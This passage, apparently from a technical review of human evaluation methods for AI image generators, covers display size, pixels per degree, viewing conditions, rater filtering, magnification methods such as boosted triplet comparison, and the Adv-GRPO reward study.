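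A later filter may have removed some of the more careful votes. Between 9 and 19 people judged each pair, and training used only pairs where their agreement gave a confidence above 95 per cent. For example, two pictures might be equally appealing except that one has a faint grid, which four of nine annotators notice. If the other five split by chance, the clean picture wins by about six or seven votes to two or three. That margin is probably too small to pass the filter, so the reward model would not be trained on the pair. Pairs with obvious faults or strong differences in appeal pass more easily.

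HPSv3 also learnt from votes that other groups had collected under other conditions. Its training set had 1.52 million pairs: about 652,000 from the new annotation, 350,000 from Pick-a-Pic, 250,000 from HPDv2, 150,000 from users' choices on the commercial image generator Midjourney, and 120,000 from ImageReward. An audit of the reward model therefore has to cover all five sources, because its score does not reflect any single presentation condition.

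### What phone and laboratory studies leave open

Rapidata's time figure is an average, and very different conditions could have produced it. If every session contained three comparisons, people spent about 4.2 seconds on each, including reading the question and pressing a button, but they spent longer if many sessions contained fewer. The app imposed a five-second wait on anyone who answered faster than a set minimum, but Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen don't give the minimum. They generated most of the images at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, but the images may have reached the phone at a different resolution.

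The laboratory studies fixed the screen and the approximate viewing distance but left gaps. "Up to 4,096 × 2,304" is the maximum resolution of an iMac and doesn't establish how large the picture was. Viewing time was also limited, since two hundred images in half an hour allow nine seconds for each, and the AGIQA-1K raters had to move a slider in that time as well.

Screen and distance together do give one useful figure, the pixels per degree, meaning how many image pixels fall within one degree of the viewer's visual field. The AGIN monitor is about 59.8 centimetres wide, so each of its 2,560 columns of pixels is 0.0234 centimetres wide. At 70 centimetres, one degree covers about 1.22 centimetres of screen, which gives

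1.22 / 0.0234 ≈ 52 pixels per degree

if the software drew one image pixel on each screen pixel. *CSFlow* assumes a laptop with pixels of 0.0114 centimetres at a distance of 50 centimetres, or about 77 pixels per degree. The difference is visible with a ruler: a 512-pixel picture would be 5.8 centimetres wide on that laptop and 12 on the AGIN monitor. The CSFlow study allowed both kinds of screen. Its generator puts more effort into the level of detail that people see best under the laptop assumption, so the missing screen data also prevent a check on whether the method works best where its design says it should.

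The CSFlow study also screened its pictures before the preference vote. Volunteers first marked single images as correct or incorrect, with instructions to accept odd colours and textures but reject faults such as extra limbs and merged objects. Only 126 of 381 pairs passed. In the second stage, 49 people made 393 choices and preferred CSFlow 65 per cent of the time. That win rate applies only to pictures without obvious structural faults, so it doesn't measure how people would weigh better texture against a missing leg.

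Even with a controlled display, people may give fine faults little weight. In AGIN, Chen and colleagues asked separately about technical quality, which includes blur and artefacts, and rationality, which is whether the content and layout make sense. They found that overall naturalness was close to

0.145 × technical score + 0.769 × rationality score

The two scores are related, so the weights don't measure independent causes. The weights are also for naturalness and might differ for preference. But the formula is a reason not to assume that raters will mark down noise just because they use a large monitor.

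### When the question changes the ranking

The Rapidata study asked people two questions in the same interface. One asked which image they preferred. The other asked which was "more plausible to exist" and had fewer odd or impossible-looking things, which the study calls coherence. The scores for each question add up to 100, apart from rounding.

| Generator | Preference | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
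| Flux.1 | 29.86 | 29.61 |
| DALL-E 3 | 24.17 | 22.92 |
| Midjourney | 23.98 | 23.37 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 21.99 | 24.09 |

DALL-E 3 came second on preference and last on coherence. Both sets of votes came through the same mobile apps, from the same images in the same layout. Only the question differed, so the change in rank is an effect of the question. It is not evidence about small screens, although it looks like the pattern of striking pictures whose faults emerge on inspection.

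The reversal is also small. The scores come from the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that generator i beats generator j is

P(i beats j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

with pᵢ and pⱼ as their scores. DALL-E 3's chance of beating Stable Diffusion 3 is 24.17 / (24.17 + 21.99), or 52.4 per cent, on preference and 48.8 per cent on coherence. Its second place on preference is barely a lead at all, at 50.2 per cent against Midjourney. An error also spoiled some of Stable Diffusion's images, affecting 19 of the 282 prompts, and this probably lowered its scores on both questions.

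A low coherence score doesn't necessarily mean malformed hands either. A cartoon dragon is less plausible than a photograph of a dog, even if it is drawn perfectly, so the wording of the question may have lowered the scores of a generator with a fanciful style. The result does show that people on phones can give different answers when asked to look for oddities. To learn what people missed because they were using phones, researchers would have to ask the same question about the same pictures on a larger screen.

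### The Adv-GRPO user study

Mao and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3 on PickScore using Adv-GRPO, their method for stopping a generator from exploiting its reward model. Whenever the generator's images began to score higher than a set of reference pictures, they retrained PickScore to favour the references. For comparison, they trained the same generator with Flow-GRPO on a fixed PickScore.

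The two generators ended with almost the same PickScore, 22.78 for Adv-GRPO and 22.82 for Flow-GRPO. Under the formula given earlier, people should choose the Flow-GRPO image about 51 per cent of the time with a gap of 0.04. But experts preferred Adv-GRPO's image quality in 70 per cent of comparisons. When Mao and colleagues replaced PickScore with a reward built on DINO, a general-purpose vision network, the new generator's win rate for quality against the PickScore-trained generator was 93.5 per cent.

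The instructions help to explain these large differences. The experts judged quality separately from aesthetics, and the definition of quality included structural coherence and freedom from artefacts. They had also studied reference examples and agreed on the criteria beforehand, which casual voters don't do. But the written protocol doesn't specify the device, picture size, zoom or viewing time, and the accompanying screenshot of the voting page doesn't show how large the pictures were on each expert's screen. The study is therefore good evidence that people looking for faults preferred the new generators, but it doesn't show whether phone users would notice the same difference.

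The number of votes is uncertain too. The main text reports 12 experts, 100 prompts for each comparison and 10 comparisons, which makes 12,000 judgements. The appendix describes 100 questions in ten groups, with three experts answering each question, which makes 300 judgements, or 30 for each comparison. With 30 votes, the margin of error on a 70 per cent win rate would be about 16 percentage points. With 1,200 it would be under 3, or somewhat more in practice, because the same 12 people voted repeatedly.

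The main text's count of 1,200 votes fits the reported 93.5 per cent better, because 1,122 wins out of 1,200 make exactly that figure and no whole number of wins out of 30 or 300 does. Out of 300, 280 wins make 93.3 per cent and 281 make 93.7. This comparison assumes the researchers left no votes out. An auditor can do this arithmetic without the raw data, but would have to get the size of the pictures from Mao and colleagues or their voting software.

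## Setting the size at which images are shown

Shrinking a picture can make it look better by hiding noise, slight blur and compression marks, or worse by hiding detail that people want to see, such as the weave of a jacket. *Image Intrinsic Scale Assessment* (Hosu, Agnolucci and colleagues, 2025) illustrates both effects with a photograph of a bird. The bird looks blurry at the original size. At a quarter of the original width, it looks crisp and the barbs of its feathers are distinct, but at a tenth of the original width, the barbs are no longer visible.

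The net effect of shrinking differs between pictures, so it can also differ between generators. Suppose generator A leaves fine noise on everything, while generator B gives skin and cloth a convincing texture. Shrinking the pictures hides the noise and the texture, which makes A look better and B look worse.

### Image pixels, screen pixels and visual angle

An image file has a fixed number of pixels, such as 1,024 by 1,024, but software may draw it on more or fewer screen pixels. The width of the displayed image in centimetres and the viewer's distance from the screen determine the angle it fills in the visual field. Wiedemann and colleagues point out that this angle matters most for the eye.

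The first step is easy to get wrong on a web page, because widths there are usually set in virtual pixels. On some Apple screens, one virtual pixel is three physical pixels wide. A picture set to a width of "1,024 pixels" can therefore cover 3,072 physical pixels, a threefold enlargement.

Pixels per degree combines the picture's size on the screen and the viewing distance in one figure:

pixels per degree ≈ 0.01745 × viewing distance in cm × image pixels per cm

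The constant is the tangent of one degree. At a distance of 100 centimetres, one degree covers about 1.745 centimetres of screen.

On the monitor that Chen and colleagues used, a picture shown with one image pixel per screen pixel has about 52 pixels per degree at a distance of 70 centimetres. If a generator leaves a grid that repeats every four pixels, the grid has 52 / 4 = 13 light-dark cycles per degree. If a phone shows the same 1,024-pixel picture 3.2 centimetres wide at a distance of 30 centimetres, the picture has 320 image pixels per centimetre. The formula then gives 0.01745 × 30 × 320, or about 168 pixels per degree, so the grid has 42 cycles per degree.

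The table adds three other displays. The laptop has about 223 screen pixels per inch, and the phone has 460.

| Display of a 1,024-pixel picture | Width of picture | Screen pixels across it | Image pixels per degree | Cycles per degree of a four-pixel grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27-inch monitor at 70 cm, one-to-one | 23.9 cm | 1,024 | 52 | 13 |
| The same monitor, half size | 12.0 cm | 512 | 105 | 26 |
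| Laptop at 50 cm, one-to-one | 11.7 cm | 1,024 | 77 | 19 |
| Phone at 30 cm, full width | 6.0 cm | about 1,090 | 89 | 22 |
| Phone at 30 cm, small picture in a feed | 3.2 cm | about 580 | 168 | 42 |

The type of device is a poor predictor of these figures. A picture that fills the width of a phone is fairly close to the laptop picture in pixels per degree, because people hold phones near their eyes. The small picture in the feed differs much more from the laptop picture, although it appears on the same phone.

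Whether anyone can see 42 cycles per degree depends on contrast. In *Resolution limit of the eye*, Ashraf, Chapiro and Mantiuk (2025) moved a monitor on rails towards and away from 18 people and asked them which of two intervals contained a striped pattern. On average, they could detect black and white stripes up to 94 pixels per degree, or 47 cycles per degree, since a cycle needs at least two pixels. The best individual results reached about 120 pixels per degree. The 20/20 standard of eyesight corresponds to only 60 pixels per degree, or 30 cycles.

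So a sharp-eyed person could, in principle, see a grid at 42 cycles per degree. But the stripes in the experiment had nearly the highest contrast a screen can produce, and the observers were mostly young people in a dark room. The finer a pattern is, the more contrast the eye needs to detect it. A faint grid over a patch of sky would almost certainly be invisible at 42 cycles per degree, and is much more likely to be visible at 13. Ashraf and colleagues note that natural images rarely contain strong contrast at such fine scales, whereas text often does. Broken lettering in a generated poster may therefore stay visible at sizes where a grid can no longer be seen.

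The average limit was higher for red-green stripes (89 pixels per degree) than for yellow-violet ones (53). Fine red and green speckle should therefore remain visible at smaller image sizes than yellow and violet speckle, if the contrast is strong enough.

A pattern can be lost on the screen before it becomes too fine for the eye to see. For example, a grid might repeat two light columns and two dark ones, in a picture that is shrunk to half its width by averaging neighbouring columns in pairs. If the pairs line up with the grid, it survives as alternating light and dark columns, but if they are off by one column, each pair mixes light and dark and the result is an even grey. The small phone picture has about 2.3 screen pixels for each cycle of the grid, barely above the minimum of two. On a phone with 400 pixels per inch, the figure would fall just below two, and the screen couldn't show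 the grid properly.

Large pictures also have a drawback, because raters looking at the centre see less detail at the edges. At 70 centimetres, the 23.9-centimetre picture fills about 19 degrees of the visual field, so its left and right edges are almost 10 degrees from the centre. Ashraf and colleagues found that the resolution limit for black and white stripes was 2.3 times lower at 10 degrees than at the centre of gaze. Raters who keep their eyes on a face in the middle can therefore miss a fine fault near the edge even at full size, so a larger picture helps most when they have time to look around it.

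### The same photographs at three sizes

Wiedemann and colleagues built the KonX database to measure how ratings change when only the image size changes. They took 210 Flickr photographs from an older collection and added 210 from Pixabay to include more high-quality images. They cropped all the photographs to the same aspect ratio and made versions 2,048, 1,024 and 512 pixels wide. The rating page showed each image pixel as one physical screen pixel, so the smallest version appeared a quarter as wide as the largest.

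Candidates had to pass tests of their ability to spot defects. The researchers required a screen larger than 14 inches with at least 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, and excluded phones and small tablets. In training, raters scored 50 photographs and had to try again whenever a score fell outside an accepted range. The 18 raters then scored each of 420 photographs twice at each of three sizes, on a slider from 1 to 100, producing the database's 45,360 ratings. Each batch contained photographs of a single size, and a rater had to repeat a batch if the rank correlation between their first and second scores for it was below 0.9.

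The study let raters choose their viewing distance, so they could lean in to inspect a small picture. Some raters also had to drag the largest version around to see all of it, because a picture 2,048 pixels wide doesn't fit on a screen 1,920 pixels wide. Both facts make the comparison somewhat less precise, but also more like ordinary computer use.

The rank correlations between sizes are 0.97 for a doubling of width and 0.93 for a fourfold difference. Preference data consist of pairs, and if scores are roughly bell-shaped, even correlations this high mean that about one pair in thirteen changes order when the width doubles, and about one in nine when it differs fourfold. Some of those reversals are rating noise and would occur even without a change of size. Reversals should be most common among pictures of similar quality, which two strong generators often produce from the same prompt.

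Showing photographs at a smaller size raised scores most for those of middling quality. Hosu and colleagues reanalysed the ratings without the photographs that had scored above about 85 out of 100 at the larger size, and the rest scored between 4 and 8 points higher on average at the smaller size. Each photograph's average score was uncertain by about 5 points either way, so the gain is clear across the set but often not for an individual picture.

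Wiedemann and colleagues told their raters to judge quality independently of size and explained that a larger picture is not necessarily better. The scores still changed with size, and the similar instruction to HPSv3's annotators may not have removed this effect either.

Raters agreed more when the pictures were larger. Wiedemann and colleagues suggest that quality may be easier to judge in large pictures, and that the best and worst pictures differ more in quality at larger sizes, which by itself raises agreement. Either way, a study that uses small pictures will probably need more raters to tell two systems apart with the same confidence.

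Wiedemann and colleagues tried to convert ratings from one size to another by fitting a curve from the older Flickr scores, which came from pictures 1,024 pixels wide, to the new scores at each size. On 70 photographs that they had held back, the curve reduced the average error by 12.8 per cent. Such a curve can correct for the tendency of middling pictures to gain, but it treats all pictures with the same original score alike. If a noisy picture and a badly composed one both scored 60, the curve gives them the same new score, although shrinking helps only the noisy one.

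Automatic quality measures have a similar problem. The KonCept model, trained on pictures 512 pixels wide, had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the raters on Flickr photographs of that width, but only 0.68 at 2,048 pixels. A measure's good match with human ratings at one size is therefore weak evidence that it will match them at another. The 224-pixel input of many reward models is a separate limitation.

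### The size at which a picture looks best

KonX has only three sizes, so it can't show where shrinking stops helping. Hosu and colleagues looked for that point in each photograph and called it the intrinsic scale: the largest display scale at which an image reaches its highest perceived quality. In their notation, s is the scale, with 1 for the original size and 0.5 for half the width. Iˢ is image I at that scale, and Q is its perceived quality. The intrinsic scale Ω is then

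Ω(I) = max ( argmax Q(Iˢ) ), for s between 0.05 and 1

The argmax is the set of scales at which quality is highest, and the max takes the largest of them. Suppose a photograph 4,000 pixels wide would score 60 at full size, 72 at scale 0.5, 78 at both 0.35 and 0.25, and 65 at 0.1. The result is 0.35, the larger of the two scales that score 78, so the photograph looks best at 1,400 pixels wide and shrinking it further would not improve its score.

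Hosu and colleagues had annotators choose the best size for each photograph with a slider, because scoring it at dozens of sizes would take far too long. Each photograph first appeared at its original size, one-to-one on the screen. The annotator shrank it until it stopped improving, then left the slider at the largest size at which shrinking it further brought no improvement. Ten freelancers with backgrounds in fields such as photography and graphic design did this twice for each of 785 photographs, with a few days between rounds. The researchers combined the 20 answers for each photograph with a geometric mean, because going from a scale of 0.2 to 0.1 halves the picture, while going from 0.6 to 0.5 reduces it by only a sixth.

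On average, the photographs looked best at about a third of their original width (a mean intrinsic scale of 0.347), though individual photographs ranged from 0.060 to 0.811. All the originals were at least 2,048 pixels wide, and those from Pixabay were over 4,000, so a third of the width is often still more than 1,000 pixels. The average therefore doesn't justify shrinking a generated image from 1,024 pixels wide to 355. A subset of the photographs also had ordinary quality scores from versions 1,024 pixels wide, and nearly all of the highest-scoring ones looked best at widths above 1,024.

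The figure also depends on the screen. At one-to-one display, a picture is smaller on a screen with more pixels per inch, so people with such screens may stop the slider earlier. Hosu and colleagues didn't fix the screen or the viewing distance, and they consider the average over several people's equipment closer to everyday viewing than a laboratory would be. That is reasonable for an average person at an average screen, but a study with one known monitor can't assume the same values.

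The method assumes that quality has a single peak, so that it rises as the picture shrinks towards its intrinsic scale and falls beyond it. It may also move in one direction throughout. Under this assumption, one measurement gives the answer for smaller copies too:

Ω(Iˢ) = Ω(I) / s if s is larger than Ω(I), and 1 otherwise

Halving the 4,000-pixel photograph to 2,000 pixels raises its intrinsic scale from 0.35 to 0.7, which again gives a size of 1,400 pixels. If the photograph has already been shrunk below 1,400 pixels, shrinking it further can't improve it, so its intrinsic scale is 1.

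Hosu and colleagues checked the assumption on KonX and found that 378 of its 420 photographs (90 per cent) had scores consistent with a single peak. The test is fairly lenient, because with three sizes a photograph fails only if it scores lowest at the middle one. If the order of the scores were random, two-thirds of photographs would still pass. Given the noise in the ratings, the researchers could not be more than 90 per cent sure that the assumption failed for any of the 42 exceptions. Experiments that change the viewing distance instead of the size also tend to find a single peak. The assumption looks sound for most photographs, although testing three sizes can't exclude smaller dips between them.

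Shrinking an image mainly affects local defects such as blur, noise and compression marks. Hosu and colleagues note that poor overall contrast and colour have less influence on the intrinsic scale.

Showing each picture at its intrinsic scale works well in a gallery or on a printed page, but poorly when comparing generators. If a clean picture and a noisy picture of the same scene have intrinsic scales of 1 and 0.4, showing each at its own best size removes the noise that the study should measure. The scales are still useful as results, because a generator whose pictures people keep wanting to shrink probably has some fine fault, even if the raters can't name it. However, measuring them with the slider is slow, at a median of 15 seconds per picture against 3 seconds for an ordinary rating.

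An existing quality model can't replace people who use a slider to choose the image size. Hosu and colleagues had one model score 100 shrunken versions of each photograph and took the size with the highest score. The rank correlation between these sizes and the ones people chose was about 0.05, which is almost no relationship. When they trained the same type of model for this task, the correlation reached 0.81 on photographs not used in training.

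### What carries over to generated pictures

All of these ratings concern the technical quality of photographs. No published study appears to have had people rate the same generated pictures at several display sizes. Chen and colleagues used one monitor at one distance, and *CSFlow* showed every picture at 512 pixels. Existing databases don't show the effect of size either. *Predicting beauty, liking, and aesthetic quality* (Bartho, Thoemmes and Redies, 2023) compared twelve image collections that include aesthetic ratings, only one of which consisted of AI-generated pictures. Those pictures apply the styles of paintings to photographs of objects, plants and animals, and all measure 600 by 450 pixels. Sizes vary within and between other collections, but so do the pictures, the raters and the questions.

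The optical part of the argument carries over best to generated images. Averaging pixels removes fine noise whether a camera or a generator produced it, and the limits of the eye don't depend on the source of the picture. A faint grid or high-frequency noise should therefore lower a generator's ratings less when the picture is small. The size of the difference is unknown, because KonX contains the mixture of defects that cameras produce, and a generator may leave only one kind.

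The results transfer less well to malformed objects. A hand that is 60 pixels wide in a 1,024-pixel picture measures 1.4 centimetres on the monitor in the example and less than 2 millimetres in the phone feed. On the phone, each finger would be a fraction of a millimetre wide, and few people would count them. But a body with a second head looks wrong at almost any size. The effect of shrinking depends on how large the malformed part is, and data from photographs of real people don't cover this.

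Preference also includes appeal, which might change with size for reasons unrelated to faults. The evidence from art is mixed. *Viewing Art in Different Contexts* (Estrada-Gonzalez, East and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which people rated larger reproductions more positively, both for a complex painting by Picasso and for a much simpler one by Miró. It also describes an experiment with projected pictures in which size did not affect how pleasant or interesting people found them, although people looked at the larger ones for longer.

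Viewing distance may explain part of the disagreement. In the projection experiment, people chose where to stand, and all of them stood further back from the larger pictures. If a picture doubles in width and the viewer stands twice as far away, it fills the same visual angle as before, with the same number of pixels per degree. Raters at a desk can move only a little, so they may respond more strongly to a change of size than gallery visitors.

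According to *How big should this object be?*, the size at which people like to see an object in a picture also depends on its size in the real world. The preference persisted when people saw only textured shapes derived from the objects. A small display might therefore suit a picture of a key better than one of a cathedral. This affects generators about equally if they receive the same prompts, but it becomes a problem when a leaderboard compares scores from different sets of prompts.

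A large display exposes noise, but it also reveals good texture and may make the whole picture more impressive. A generator that renders fine detail well could therefore score higher at full size than at the small size of a feed.

### Practical settings

When raters are meant to examine images closely on a desktop monitor, one-to-one display is a sensible starting point because it shows every pixel the generator produced and adds none. Web pages set image widths in virtual pixels, so on a screen where each virtual pixel is two physical pixels wide, a 1,024-pixel-wide image needs a width of 512 virtual pixels. The page can read the ratio of physical to virtual pixels from the browser and store it with each vote.

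Some faults can be hard to see even at one-to-one display. The eye is most sensitive to patterns of a few cycles per degree, and the four-pixel grid has 13 cycles per degree on the monitor at 70 centimetres. Leaning in to 35 centimetres halves this to 6.5, which makes the grid easier to see. When the aim is to find faults, study designers should let raters lean in and record that they allowed it. Finer faults may need magnification beyond one-to-one.

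Side-by-side pairs need more room than many screens have. Two pictures, each 1,024 pixels wide, take up 2,048 screen pixels plus a gap. They fit on a monitor 2,560 pixels wide but not on one 1,920 pixels wide, where the browser will typically shrink both or cut them off, depending on the page's code. The page can check the window's width before each pair and, if it is too narrow, prompt the rater to enlarge it or block the session. Without this check, some votes will come from full-size pictures and others from pictures at nine-tenths of their size, and researchers cannot tell from the data which are which.

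If one generator produces images 1,024 pixels wide and another 2,048, one-to-one display makes the second picture twice as wide, and its size may influence raters' votes. Showing both at the same width is usually fairer, since they would occupy the same space in most products. But if that width is 1,024 screen pixels, three-quarters of the second picture's pixels are lost. Keeping them all requires showing both pictures 2,048 screen pixels wide, which is 32 centimetres on a 27-inch monitor with 3,840 by 2,160 pixels. Two pictures of that width don't fit side by side, so raters have to see them in turn. The smaller picture also has to be enlarged, and the report should name the method, since some methods soften a picture and others leave jagged edges.

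For a casual presentation, the designer should set the width in centimetres, at about 6 for a picture that fills a phone screen and about 3 for each of two pictures side by side. Shrinking the files beforehand with a known method is safer than leaving the resizing to each browser. Wiedemann and colleagues and Hosu and colleagues both used Lanczos resampling, which keeps fine detail fairly well and limits false patterns. On phones, the designer can still only guess the viewing distance. An error in the distance produces an equal percentage error in pixels per degree, so a rater who holds the phone at 40 centimetres instead of 30 sees a third more pixels per degree than planned.

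Automatic measures computed alongside the ratings also need a fixed image size. *A toolbox for calculating quantitative image properties in aesthetics research* warns that several common measures, including those for complexity, change with image size. It recommends the same or a similar size for all pictures, with at least 1,024 pixels on the longer side. If researchers meet this recommendation by measuring the original files but show raters small copies, the results will describe detail that the raters never saw.

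Before the main study, the designer can also use the test with faults added to clean pictures to check whether the chosen size suits its purpose. A few raters view the clean and damaged copies at the planned size, then at half and twice that size. If they can pick out the damaged copies only at twice the planned size, raters in the main study will miss that fault, and the designer can either enlarge the pictures or state the limit in the report.

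## Controlling the screen and allowing magnified inspection

Screen brightness and room lighting can change what raters see, even when the picture is the same width. Noise in the shadows stands out on a bright monitor in a dark room, but reflections can hide it on a dim laptop beside a window. A laboratory can fix such settings by hand, while a remote study can measure some of them and has to ask raters about the rest.

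### Screen, room and distance

The ITU recommends one set of viewing conditions for laboratories and another that imitates home viewing but is slightly more demanding than usual. In the table, candelas per square metre (cd/m²) measure the brightness of a screen and lux measures the light falling on it.

| Setting | ITU laboratory | ITU home | Remote study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightest white | 70–250 cd/m² | 70–500 cd/m² | Ask about the brightness setting |
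| Darkest black | At most 2% of white | At most 2% of white | Test with faint patches |
| Room light | Low | 200 lux on the screen | Ask |
| Viewing distance | Preferred or design distance | Preferred or design distance | Ask, or estimate |
| Screen size | Report, with make and model | Report, with make and model | Measure against a bank card |
| Pixels and scaling | Scaling must not add artefacts | Scaling must not add artefacts | Read from the browser |
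| Colour range | Check the display beforehand | Check the display beforehand | Read a rough class from the browser |

The preferred distance is based on data about where people like to sit. The design distance is the point at which neighbouring pixels are one-sixtieth of a degree apart, or 60 pixels per degree at one-to-one display. This is about 80 centimetres for a 27-inch, 2,560 by 1,440 monitor and about 96 centimetres for a 24-inch, 1,920 by 1,080 one. Many people sit closer than that at a desk, so viewers at the design distance in a laboratory may see less fine detail than people in an ordinary office.

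The ITU also tells laboratories to switch off image processing on consumer displays. Sharpening can exaggerate the faint grid pattern that a generator leaves in an image, and noise reduction can remove it. At least 15 observers should take part, and their eyesight and colour vision should be tested first.

Older protocols often cite ITU's P.913, *Methods for the subjective assessment of video quality* (2021), which covered tests in any environment. The ITU moved that content into P.910, the companion text on multimedia, then deleted P.913 in February 2024. New studies should cite P.910 instead.

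In a remote study, the software can read the screen's size in pixels from the browser. It should also read the ratio of physical to virtual pixels before every picture, because this ratio changes when a rater enlarges the page. Requiring a minimum number of pixels doesn't exclude phones, because many have more than 1,080 by 2,000. To measure the screen's physical size, researchers can ask raters to hold a bank card, which is 8.56 centimetres wide, against the screen and adjust a rectangle to match.

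The eye's blind spot gives a rough viewing distance. The rater covers the left eye and stares at a mark while a dot moves to the right until it disappears, at about 13.5 degrees from the mark. If that happens 12 centimetres away, the distance is

12 / tan 13.5° ≈ 50 cm

The blind spot's position varies between people, and an error of one degree changes the answer by about 7 per cent.

Brightness is harder to check. Raters can count the near-black patches they see on a black page, which shows whether glare or a poor setting is hiding the shadows but doesn't measure brightness in cd/m². Raters should turn off any night mode, since it tints the screen orange and a browser normally can't detect it. Wiedemann and colleagues warn that self-reports can be unreliable. They left viewing distance free partly because an enforced posture can be uncomfortable and distract people from the task.

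### A null result on five photographs

*Quality Assessment of Low Light Restored Images* (Kannan, Malik and Soundararajan, 2022) compared scores for five randomly chosen pictures and found no statistically significant differences between the averages of people who reported different screen sizes, resolutions or viewing distances. They had given these details in a compulsory survey. In the full study, 88 people rated 1,035 pictures online, most of them dark photographs that software had brightened or cleaned of noise.

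The test could easily have missed a real effect. Each picture had about 20 ratings, so an even split leaves ten people in each group. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 15 points out of 100, the standard error of the difference is

15 × √(1/10 + 1/10) ≈ 6.7 points

and only a difference of about 14 points would count as significant. When the KonX photographs appeared at a smaller size, scores typically rose by 4 to 8 points. A test like this one would detect a true difference of 6 points only about one time in seven.

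The scoring method may have hidden an effect too. Kannan and colleagues subtracted each person's average for the session from that person's scores and divided by their standard deviation. If a small screen led someone to rate every picture 6 points higher, the subtraction would remove the whole increase. The comparison by screen presumably used the adjusted scores, so it could find only effects that differed between pictures, and five pictures are very few for that. The researchers say the result doesn't rule out an influence.

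They also had ten people rate 166 of the pictures in a laboratory, and those scores correlated at 0.89 with the online ones. Two random halves of the online group agreed only slightly better, at 0.93. This is decent evidence that uncontrolled screens preserve the broad order of pictures that range from poor to good. It is weak evidence about fine faults, partly because the laboratory setup was not very sensitive to them. People sat four screen heights, or about 120 centimetres, from a 24-inch monitor, which gives about 75 pixels per degree at one-to-one display. At 60 centimetres the same monitor would give 38 pixels per degree, and fine noise would be easier to see.

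### Optional zoom, crops and fixed magnification

When faults are too fine to see at one-to-one display, researchers can let raters zoom in when they like, give them full-resolution crops, or enlarge everything by a fixed factor.

| Design | Main advantage | Main weakness | What to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optional zoom | Raters can check whatever looks suspicious | Some raters never use it | Zoom level, area viewed and time, for each picture |
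| Full-resolution crops | Every rater sees the chosen detail | Crops remove context and can miss the worst fault | Position of each crop and the rule for choosing it |
| Fixed magnification | The increase in size is known | Enlargement can add blur or visible blocks | Factor and resampling method |

Optional zoom is an uncontrolled setting unless the software logs its use. "Raters could zoom" might describe a study in which everyone inspected every hand at triple size or one in which nobody zoomed at all. Even with a log, comparing the votes of raters who zoomed with the votes of those who didn't won't show the effect of zooming, because raters may zoom when they already suspect a fault. Measuring that effect requires assigning zoom at random.

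Hosu and colleagues' slider for measuring intrinsic scale is a good example of logging image size, because the size each person chose was the recorded answer. They report that this method was several times more sensitive to subtle differences than ordinary quality ratings, and they think this is because it encourages people to compare sizes. They tested it on the technical quality of photographs, so the gain may not apply to preferences between generated pictures.

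Choosing where to crop is difficult because two images generated from the same prompt have different layouts, and the same coordinates may contain a hand in one and sky in the other. A fair rule might be to show every face and hand plus two random areas, or to cut the whole image into overlapping tiles. Tiles cover everything but take longer to rate. Votes on crops can't replace a vote on the whole image, because a person looking at one crop can't tell that the body has a third arm elsewhere.

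Doubling a picture's displayed size has the same effect on pixels per degree as halving the viewing distance. Much greater magnification tends to reveal individual pixels or blur from resampling, and raters may blame the generator for either.

### Boosted triplet comparison

Researchers in image compression have measured how much magnification helps. Men, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Subjective Image Quality Assessment with Boosted Triplet Comparisons*, showed people an original photograph between two damaged copies and asked which copy looked more like the original. They combined this task with three ways of making the damage easier to see:

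1. Zooming. They cut out an area of 256 by 192 pixels and enlarged it to 512 by 384. They chose the area by hand and asked raters not to zoom for themselves, so that everyone had the same view. They acknowledge that a crop may leave out the worst damage.
2. Artefact amplification. They doubled the difference between the original and the copy at every pixel. If v is the original value and w the damaged one, the new value is v + 2(w − v). A pixel that had changed from 120 to 123 becomes 126. Where the result would fall outside the range of 0 to 255, they amplified less.
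3. Flicker. Each damaged copy alternated with the original in the same place, at 8 times a second, a rate to which the eye is especially sensitive. Areas that match stay still, and areas that differ flicker. People chose the side that flickered more, without having to look back and forth and remember details.

The scores are in just noticeable differences (JND). When two images are one JND apart, half the people see the difference and half of the others guess correctly, so 75 per cent of forced-choice answers are correct. The experiment used ten photographs and seven types of damage, including blur, noise and compression, in steps meant to reach 3 JND under plain viewing. About 707,000 answers remained after unreliable ones were removed.

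| View | Measured range of the same damage | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3.1 JND | 77.0% |
| Zoom | Up to about 4 JND | 80.0% |
| Amplification | Up to about 4 JND | 80.0% |
| Zoom and amplification | About 4 JND | 77.9% |
| Flicker | About 5 JND | 84.7% |
| Zoom and flicker | About 6.5 JND | 88.0% |
| Amplification and flicker | About 6.5 JND | 87.1% |
| All three | Nearly 9 JND | 86.3% |

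The gain was greatest for slight damage. At the lowest level, 0.25 JND, people comparing the original with a copy answered correctly 52 per cent of the time without the three methods, barely better than guessing, and 88 per cent of the time with all three. They also answered a little faster with the methods, in 2.0 seconds instead of 2.3.

A second experiment, on motion blur alone, also used damaged pictures as the reference, which kept the differences small. In this experiment, 300 to 400 boosted answers gave results as precise as 10,000 plain ones. For a study of generated pictures, though, the most relevant figure is the modest gain from zoom alone, because flicker and amplification both need an original.

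### The JPEG AIC-3 method

A boosted score exaggerates what people would see in normal use. The JPEG committee addressed this in its AIC-3 (Assessment of Image Coding) test method. In *Fine-grained subjective visual quality assessment for high-fidelity compressed images*, Testolina, Jenadeleh and colleagues (2024) tried the method on five photographs, each compressed by five programs at ten levels.

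Most comparisons used double zoom, double amplification and flicker at 10 times a second. A smaller set used the untouched pictures. In these plain comparisons, the rater held a button to switch between a compressed picture and its original, at most twice a second, and had to do so at least once before answering. The researchers then fitted a curve from the boosted scores to the plain ones:

plain score = a × boosted score + b × (boosted score)²

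For example, with invented values of 0.4 for a and 0.02 for b, a boosted score of 4 JND converts to 0.4 × 4 + 0.02 × 4², or 1.92 JND. The boosted scores were about twice as large as the plain ones, and after conversion they were about twice as precise as plain comparisons alone.

Testolina and colleagues got the best conversions by using separate values of a and b for each pairing of photograph and compression program. Similarly, Men and colleagues found that zoom and flicker raised 3 JND of jitter (small random shifts of pixels) to 7, but 3 JND of blurred colour to only 5.5. Magnification can therefore change which of two faults looks worse. If one generator leaves jitter and another blurs colour, magnification will affect their scores differently (a condition-by-system interaction), and dividing all magnified scores by two won't correct this.

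The AIC-3 trial also had to discard nearly half of its crowdsourced batches. The researchers kept only batches with at least 70 per cent correct answers on questions that compared an original with its most damaged copy, which left 615 of 1,166 boosted batches and 260 of 494 plain ones.

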